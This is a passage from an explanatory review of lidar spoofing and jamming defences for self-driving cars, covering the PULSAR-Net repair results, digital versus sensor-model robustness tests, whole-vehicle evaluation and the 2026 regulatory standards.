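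PULSAR-Net raised accuracy from zero to between 75% and 92% of the original level. Yoshida and colleagues write that it restores almost the same accuracy as without an attack, which is fair for PointPillars on nuScenes but generous for the other three cases.

When at least four lasers fired together, the repair method placed 83% to 87% of the points in nuScenes, and about 90% of those in KITTI, within 0.5 m of their true distance. With only one laser firing at a time, it placed 68% of the nuScenes points correctly, but the detection scores were only 0.9 for PointPillars and 0.2 for CenterPoint. The remaining third of the points were apparently enough to make detection fail. Reporting only the share of corrected points could therefore make a defence look far more useful than it is.

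A version trained on nuScenes also corrected 82% of the points in KITTI, while one trained on KITTI corrected only 59% in nuScenes. The 82% result suggests that the network learned something general about jamming. But the same program generated both sets of attacks, as the team acknowledges, so the network might have learned to recognise that program's quirks.

### On a real sensor

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Yoshida and colleagues tested their system with real light. They worked with a major lidar supplier on a sensor that outputs its waveforms, fires 96 lasers at once and covers about 90° horizontally. They jammed the sensor and repaired its data with the network trained on simulated nuScenes waveforms, without adapting the network to the new sensor. The results cover four stationary scenes and three drives of 100 frames each, at speeds up to 30.5 km/h.

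| Detector | Stationary, no attack | Stationary, jammed | Stationary, repaired | Driving, jammed | Driving, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 49.7 | 0.1 | 49.8 | 0.7 | 50.7 |
| CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.2 | 63.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 44.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 53.8 |

This is strong evidence that the true echoes survive jamming on at least one real lidar, and that a network trained only on simulated attacks can find them. It also makes saturation less of a concern, at least at the attack strengths tested.

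With CenterPoint, the repair made 92% of the hidden vehicles detectable in the stationary scenes and 73% in the drives. The team counted a detection as correct at an IoU of 0.4, which allows a box for a 4 m car to be 1.7 m too far forward. They could not repeat the drives exactly without the attack, so nobody knows how many of the missing 27% the detector would have missed anyway. The timing of those misses also matters, because a tracker can bridge isolated gaps but not a second or more without any detection.

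In the stationary scenes, all three detectors scored higher on repaired data than on unattacked data, though PointPillars gained only 0.1. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the waveforms contain useful detail that the sensor's normal processing loses. That is possible, but four scenes of nearly identical frames are too few to establish it.

The team did not separately analyse false objects in the drives, and points left over from the attack could still make a car brake unnecessarily. They expect PULSAR-Net to run only after another program has detected jamming, and they still want the car to slow down or find a safe place to stop. The network processes about 32 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is fast enough, but a car's computer also has to run many other programs.

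The defence relies on the attacker being unable to send different pulses to receivers that listen at the same moment. Yoshida and colleagues consider such an attack impractical against a moving car, but they did not test it or chosen-pattern injection.

Whether carmakers could use the method depends on how many lasers their lidar fires at once. With a single laser, PULSAR-Net restored almost no detection on nuScenes, and four of the newer models in the 2024 study, among them the XT32 and the Livox Horizon, fire one at a time. Yoshida and colleagues list commercial lidars that fire 8, 16 or 32 together, including a version of the AT128 from the 2025 road trials. Lidar manufacturers would also have to give access to the waveform, as Yoshida and colleagues urge them to do.

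## Should robustness tests model the sensor?

A test that edits finished point clouds cannot show any benefit from timing randomisation, pulse fingerprinting or PULSAR-Net, which repairs the data before a point cloud exists. Many machine-learning researchers still test lidar detectors this way, and not only because it is convenient. Writing both kinds of test as sets makes the dispute easier to judge.

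### Two sets of altered scans

Let *x* be an ordinary point cloud. A typical digital test looks for the most damaging member of

*B*(*x*) = {*x*′ : ‖*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point *i*},

which is every point cloud in which no point has moved further than ε, in any direction. A sensor-model test starts from the scene *s* and searches

*R*(*s*) = {*T*(*s*, *a*) : *a* ∈ *A*}.

*A* is the set of actions available to the attacker, *a* is one of them, and *T* is the sensor, including its filters. With no attack, *T*(*s*, 0) is the ordinary scan *x*.

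A detector is robust over a set if it gives an acceptable answer for every member. If *R*(*s*) lay inside *B*(*x*), robustness over *B*(*x*) would guarantee robustness over *R*(*s*). Without that containment there is no guarantee, even if *B*(*x*) is the larger set.

A false echo that moves a point from 20 m to 5 m along its beam moves it 15 m, which is 150 times the typical limit of ε = 10 cm, so passing the digital test doesn't show that a detector can withstand this attack. The set of changes the test allows, *B*(*x*), also lets each point move anywhere inside a ball 20 cm across, while a spoofer can only place the point on its beam, which crosses the ball along a single line. The digital test can therefore fail a detector on scans that no lidar would produce, and pass one that an ordinary removal attack would defeat.

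Two experiments on KITTI suggest how much modelling the sensor matters, because they reached almost opposite conclusions with the same 10 cm limit on how far points could move. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) let points move in any direction, and the accuracy of PointPillars fell from 67.2% to 4.9%. Jin and colleagues, imitating radio interference, moved points only along their beams, and all five of their detectors kept more than 92% of their accuracy. The experiments also differed in how they chose the shifts. Zhang, Hou and Yuan looked for the worst combination using the network's gradients, which show how a small shift in each point would change the detector's error. Jin and colleagues seem not to have optimised their shifts.

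### The missing way back to the scene

Security researchers encountered this problem in software before lidar researchers did. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space (the numbers a model receives) from the problem space of real objects, such as working Android apps. An attacker may know exactly which numbers would fool the model but be unable to build a working app that produces them. Similarly, a lidar attacker may find a damaging *x*′ for which no action *a* satisfies *T*(*s*, *a*) = *x*′.

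"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" asks anyone who designs a realistic attack to state which changes the attacker can make, what the altered object must still do, whether it would look plausible to a person, and which processing steps it must survive. Plausibility to a person matters little for a point cloud that nobody looks at, but the other three questions apply well to lidar spoofing. The attacker can move points along the beams, and the minimum-range filter is one of the processing steps.

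Pierazzi and colleagues also describe side effects, which are unwanted changes that come with the intended one. In lidar, one side effect of adding a false point is losing the true point behind it. This loss can help the attacker or reveal the attack, but a digital test that adds points freely leaves it out.

The set notation also shows a limit on what any detector can achieve. Suppose *s*₁ is an empty road and *s*₂ is the same road with a parked car. If some action makes

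*T*(*s*₁, *a*) = *T*(*s*₂, 0),

the detector receives identical data in both cases. It has to give the same answer, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Retraining can't help. A tester who finds such an action has learned something about the sensor, and the remedy is a different sensor or a second source of information.

### What a sensor model adds

The strongest argument for modelling the sensor is that the results then describe something an attacker could do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) made a version of this argument about image classifiers. It argued that researchers often justified small-perturbation tests as security work without naming a situation in which an attacker would be limited to small changes. The defences that did best in those tests also seemed not to carry over to other kinds of attack. The paper advised researchers to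 adopt a realistic attacker or give a different reason for studying small changes.

The error measurements on nine lidars showed that the choice of attacker model affects the results of lidar robustness tests as well as their interpretation. A sensor model can also expose faults outside the neural network, such as the filter that deletes a pedestrian's points before the detector receives them.

Digital tests are no use for comparing sensor defences. Pulse fingerprinting changes *T*, and therefore *R*(*s*), ideally by removing the most dangerous scans, but it doesn't change *B*(*x*), which depends only on the recorded points and ε. If a carmaker replaced an unprotected lidar with a well-protected one that returned the same ordinary scans, its digital robustness score would not change.

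All of this depends on *T* and *A* being right. The removal rates in *ATLAS* fit one Hesai sensor but not another, and better spoofers have exceeded the 200-point limit that defences once relied on.

### What a digital test is good for

Digital tests save time, sometimes a great deal of it. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed realistic and unrealistic attacks in three fields outside lidar. Realistic examples took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones. The largest gap was for malware, at 45 seconds against 0.002 seconds per example. Someone also has to design the realistic attack, which can take longer than running it.

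Tests that don't model the sensor can also use gradients, which makes them good at finding weaknesses inside a network. Zhang, Hou and Yuan investigated why PointPillars did so much worse than other voxel-based detectors. Changing the width of its columns made little difference. The cause was two sets of distances that PointPillars computes for each point, one from the centre of its column and one from the average position of the points there. With these removed, the network kept 64% of its original accuracy under the 10 cm attack, up from 7%. A designer can use this finding, and it required no spoofer or knowledge of any lidar's firing pattern.

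Even so, a digital test tries only some of the perturbations in its set, so a detector can appear robust because the search missed the ones that would fool it. The voxel-based detector SECOND kept 94% of its accuracy when Zhang, Hou and Yuan applied the attack in the normal way, 71% when they reversed the direction of every shift, and 50% when they used shifts designed to fool a different detector, PointRCNN. The normal attack worked badly because voxel-based networks average the points in each cell, so all the points in a cell receive the same shift, and some then cross into neighbouring cells. Zhang, Hou and Yuan therefore do not conclude that voxel-based detectors are more robust.

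They also argue that changes like theirs could plausibly occur without an attacker, because real lidars make range errors, lose points on dark surfaces and pick up stray pulses. This argument holds for the size of the changes but is much less convincing for their pattern, because errors from rain or a vibrating mount would not be expected to shift thousands of points in the directions that most degrade one particular network's output.

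Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on easily generated, unrealistic examples protects some detectors against realistic attacks but not others. It protected a detector of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers) about as well as training on realistic examples did. It gave limited protection to text classifiers and none to the malware detector, and generating more examples didn't close the gap. The unrealistic examples helped when they changed the input in similar directions to the real attack and by similar amounts. If the same holds for lidar, which the study did not include, training on 10 cm shifts should do little against displacements of many metres along a beam.

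### Preparing for stronger attackers

Nobody knows what a spoofer will be able to do in five years, so supporters of digital tests can fairly say that a test shouldn't depend on today's equipment. But a 10 cm limit doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes a dense phantom car however good spoofers become.

A more useful precaution would keep the sensor's geometry but loosen the limits on the attacker, who could set any beam's reading to any distance or to no return. This covers far more attacks than anyone has demonstrated, though it leaves out errors of direction, such as those caused by tape on the sensor. It also includes perfect phantoms and complete removals, on which every lidar-only detector must fail, so a single pass mark for the whole set would be meaningless. It would be more useful to report how quickly a detector gets worse as the attacker's abilities increase, as Hau and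 colleagues did in 2021.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) falls between the two camps. Its simulated attacker can remove points or move them along their beams, but only in a limited number of narrow slices of the lidar's view. The attacker has no access to the network's internals but can query its confidence scores. The stated aim is to study the detectors' sensitivity, not to imitate a particular spoofer.

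On KITTI and nuScenes recordings, with PointPillars and SECOND as the main targets, the attack lowered the share of real objects detected by more than 15 percentage points while changing 25% to 50% fewer slices than the best earlier method. This is good evidence that these detectors rely heavily on a small part of each object, and a designer could try to spread that reliance across more of the object. It is weaker evidence about attacks on real roads, because an outsider would not normally see a passing car's confidence scores, although the team also tested an attacker who did not know which detector the car used. The published removal trials on newer lidars also affected continuous sectors, so the simulated attacker has finer control than those trials demonstrated.

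### Fog is the commoner danger

Another objection to testing against either digital or sensor-model attacks is that a company with a limited budget could reasonably start with fog, snow and dirty sensors. These affect cars every winter, while there is no publicly confirmed case of lidar spoofing on a public road.

Researchers have built several benchmarks that test perception models on damaged sensor data. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses KITTI-C, which contains 27 types of synthetic damage to lidar and camera data. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) lists Robo3D's eight types for lidar: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk between lidars, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. Researchers usually train a model on clean recordings and test it on damaged ones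 without further training.

Weather researchers can also check their simulations against real measurements. The DENSE dataset covers more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and includes about 1,500 samples recorded under controlled conditions in a fog chamber. The 2025 restoration study tested its method on 442 of the dataset's fog samples and on synthetic fog. Spoofing researchers appear to have no public dataset of comparable size.

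Natural-corruption benchmarks do not settle whether robustness tests should model the sensor, because their designers have to make the same choice. According to *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), some weather researchers add physically based fog and snow to clean scans. Crosstalk is simulated more crudely. In the version that Zhang, Hou and Yuan adopt from Robo3D, a program copies 0.8% of the points, shifts the copies by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 m, and adds them to the scan. Because the shifts go in all directions, most of the copies land off their beams, where a stray pulse could not put them. This method is a digital perturbation, even though crosstalk is the natural corruption closest to spoofing.

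The scoring also suits common faults better than attacks. Robo3D's main measure, mean corruption error, divides a model's errors under each type of damage by those of a reference model and averages the results. If a detector's ratio is 0.9 for seven types and 1.5 for crosstalk, the average is 0.975, so the detector ranks slightly better than the reference although it makes 50% more errors under crosstalk. An average is reasonable for weather, which doesn't depend on the detector's weaknesses, but an attacker would choose crosstalk because the detector is weakest there. *ATLAS* points out that these benchmarks leave deliberate attacks largely untested.

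### Objects on a car's roof

An attacker can also fool a lidar without false light, by putting a specially shaped object where the sensor will scan it. The sensor model for these attacks is comparatively simple because the lidar works normally and measures a real surface. A simulator mostly has to calculate where each beam meets the object.

In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised rounded objects that sit on a car's roof and make detectors miss the car. They tested the objects in KITTI scans and in the driving simulator CARLA. They then 3D-printed one, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real lidar. The object also fooled the detection system that used this lidar, and the team concludes that simulation can be an effective proxy for physical tests.

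That conclusion rests on one small trial with no reported success rate. It is believable for this kind of attack because the result depends mainly on geometry, but the team's own simulations show how easily a result can change between settings. For each detector, they measured the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Detector | Plain sphere, KITTI | Optimised object, KITTI | Plain sphere, CARLA | Optimised object, CARLA |
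|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15% | 35% | 48% | 56% |
| PV-RCNN | 22% | 32% | 41% | 39% |
| Voxel RCNN | 11% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| SECOND | 10% | 17% | 47% | 46% |

On KITTI, where the team designed the objects, optimising the shape always helped. On the CARLA recordings, it helped only against PointRCNN, and a plain sphere did as well or slightly better against the other three. In all the simulations, a lump on the roof made a car harder to detect, but the results differ on whether its exact shape matters, and finding that shape is the purpose of a digital search.

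The simulated scans may also have been too clean. In a scene where another car cuts in, PointPillars scored 0.61 on unaltered cars, but 0.73 after the team added random noise to the scan. Noise should not make detection easier. The network was trained on real recordings, so the perfectly smooth surfaces in the simulation probably differed too much from its training data.

Cheng and colleagues also set the brightness of every echo to zero to study shape alone. On a road, an object's material affects how much light returns and whether the lidar records a point. They left physical trials out of their standard test procedure because of cost, complexity and the lack of agreed methods.

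Spoofing is harder to simulate, because the model must also reproduce how the receiver responds to light the lidar did not emit. For example, Nagata and colleagues' simulation of attacks on positioning ranked injection and removal in the wrong order.

### Judging the whole car

Some researchers think what the car does matters more than how realistic the detector's input is. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two gaps. Sensor models address the first, between an attacker's physical action and the data the network receives. The second is between the network's mistake and the car's behaviour. A missed detection may not change that behaviour if the object is too far away to matter or a tracker keeps following it despite the miss.

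Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving software. Only 25.4% of the work tested the whole driving system, on a real vehicle or in simulation. The share was 7.4% for attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied kind. By comparison, every drone attack study in an earlier survey had tested the complete system.

To show why this matters, they tested three published attacks that use altered stop signs to fool a camera. They ran each attack in a driving simulator under 45 combinations of five speeds, three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. All three looked very effective at the detector level. ShapeShifter, for example, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m. But the other two never made the car cross the stop line illegally, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph. The tracker had registered the sign before the attack began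 to work, and it kept the sign in memory while the car stopped.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a similar result for other attacks that hide objects. None of the representative earlier methods affected driving in a complete simulated system. Attacks designed with the rest of the system in mind had a much stronger effect, so a failed attack on a whole car may only show that its designers didn't account for the rest of the system.

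Lidar removal also differs from the stop-sign attacks. In the 2024 simulations, the detector missed the obstacle almost continuously, so Apollo's tracker did not protect the car. Later stages can even enlarge an error. The 2025 survey *SoK* describes how a car may brake hard for a phantom still some distance away because its prediction software expects the phantom to move into its path.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts a system-level attack as successful only if the network's mistake leads to a system failure. That standard is right for claims about crashes, but too strict to be the only one for a component. A detector that fails often may be paired with a tracker that compensates for its errors, then later go into a car with a different tracker.

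Cost and safety limit how often anyone can apply the stricter standard. Shen and colleagues estimate that a suitable research vehicle costs about $250,000, and crash tests are dangerous. They prefer to do most of the work in simulation and use real vehicles to check it. They compared their simulator's stop-sign results with 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. Squaring this gives 0.56, so the simulation accounted for a little over half of the variation in detection results. That makes it useful for comparing attacks, but it falls well short of predicting the result of a particular drive. The comparison also used a camera and a printed sign, so it isn't evidence about simulated lidar spoofing.

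### Choosing a test

| Test | What it can establish | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Which small changes break a network, and which part of the network is responsible | Large displacements, sensor filters and defences inside the sensor | Low: recorded data and a computer |
| Sensor-model | How a detector responds to false data that the modelled sensor and attacker could produce | Whatever the model leaves out, including stronger attackers | Moderate: someone must first measure real sensors, but repeats are cheap |
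| Hardware | That an effect occurs on a particular sensor, and how reliably | Other sensors and conditions, and often the software | High: sensors, equipment and laser-safety precautions |
| Whole-vehicle | Whether the car brakes, swerves or crashes | Which component was at fault, and other speeds, roads and software versions | Highest on a real car, moderate in simulation |

Whether a robustness test should model the sensor depends on what the test is meant to show. A designer can learn a lot from digital tests about how to improve a network, but the scores don't measure resistance to spoofing. Supporting any claim about spoofing requires at least a sensor model, based on hardware measurements from a sensor like the one on the car. Showing whether spoofing would cause a crash also requires including the tracker, the planner and the other sensors in the test.

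The tests work best together. A gradient search can identify possible weaknesses in a detector, and a sensor model can then rule out the changes that no lidar would produce. That leaves a small number of cases to try on real equipment, where each trial is expensive.

### What the rules require in 2026

The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. It requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval. The approval authority must also run tests to check that the manufacturer has put those measures in place.

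The regulation leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer and the authority. Its annex of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held against a sensor on the gearbox, and it does not mention lidar. A careful manufacturer could include spoofing in its risk assessment, and an authority could ask about it, but the regulation does not require a spoofing test.

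ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity engineering standard that many manufacturers use to meet Regulation 155, describes how to carry out the assessment. Engineers list possible attacks, estimate the harm and rate how feasible each attack is. The rating can take into account the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity that the attack requires. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies or tests for particular sensors. Published hardware trials can affect the feasibility ratings, so they matter even without a compulsory test. An engineer who rated long-range removal as infeasible in 2023 would have had to reconsider after the 2025 road trials.

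ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is not good enough for the situation, such as a lidar that performs badly in fog. It explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. Stray pulses from a passing car's lidar therefore fall under ISO 21448, while identical pulses from an attacker fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. This division suits how companies organise their safety and security teams, but it could leave each team assuming the other has tested how the sensor responds to light it did not emit.

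ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the safety standards to AI components in road vehicles. It covers inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. It calls for evidence that a component is robust enough for its purpose but gives no detailed instructions for particular AI methods. It therefore does not specify whether a lidar detector needs a digital test or a sensor-model test.

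The ISO draft on accidental interference between lidars is the test standard that comes closest to covering spoofing. It tests real sensors with real light but leaves out deliberate attacks.

Rules for automated driving mostly refer to the general cybersecurity rules. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, and compliance with Regulation 155 counts as proof. A UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and put it forward for adoption that June. The draft centres on the manufacturer's safety management and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, backed by tests and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer could include spoofing results in its safety case, but the draft does not depend on a fixed list of attacks.

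Cheng and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as a reason to test physical attacks. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist inputs designed to make them fail, but most of its requirements do not apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules. Lawmakers are instead supposed to take those requirements into account when they write future vehicle legislation.

The clearest official reference to the problem comes from the United States, which does not apply the UN regulations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2022 cybersecurity guidance advises manufacturers to consider attacks on sensors, including lidar jamming and spoofing. The guidance is voluntary and does not specify a test.

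As of December 2026, none of these rules and standards appears to require a spoofing test on lidar hardware, and there is no agreed attack strength, distance or pass mark for such a test. Two manufacturers could both state that they had tested their cars against lidar spoofing when one had edited recorded scans and the other had shone a laser at a moving vehicle. A buyer or regulator who read only the statements could not tell which manufacturer had used which method.
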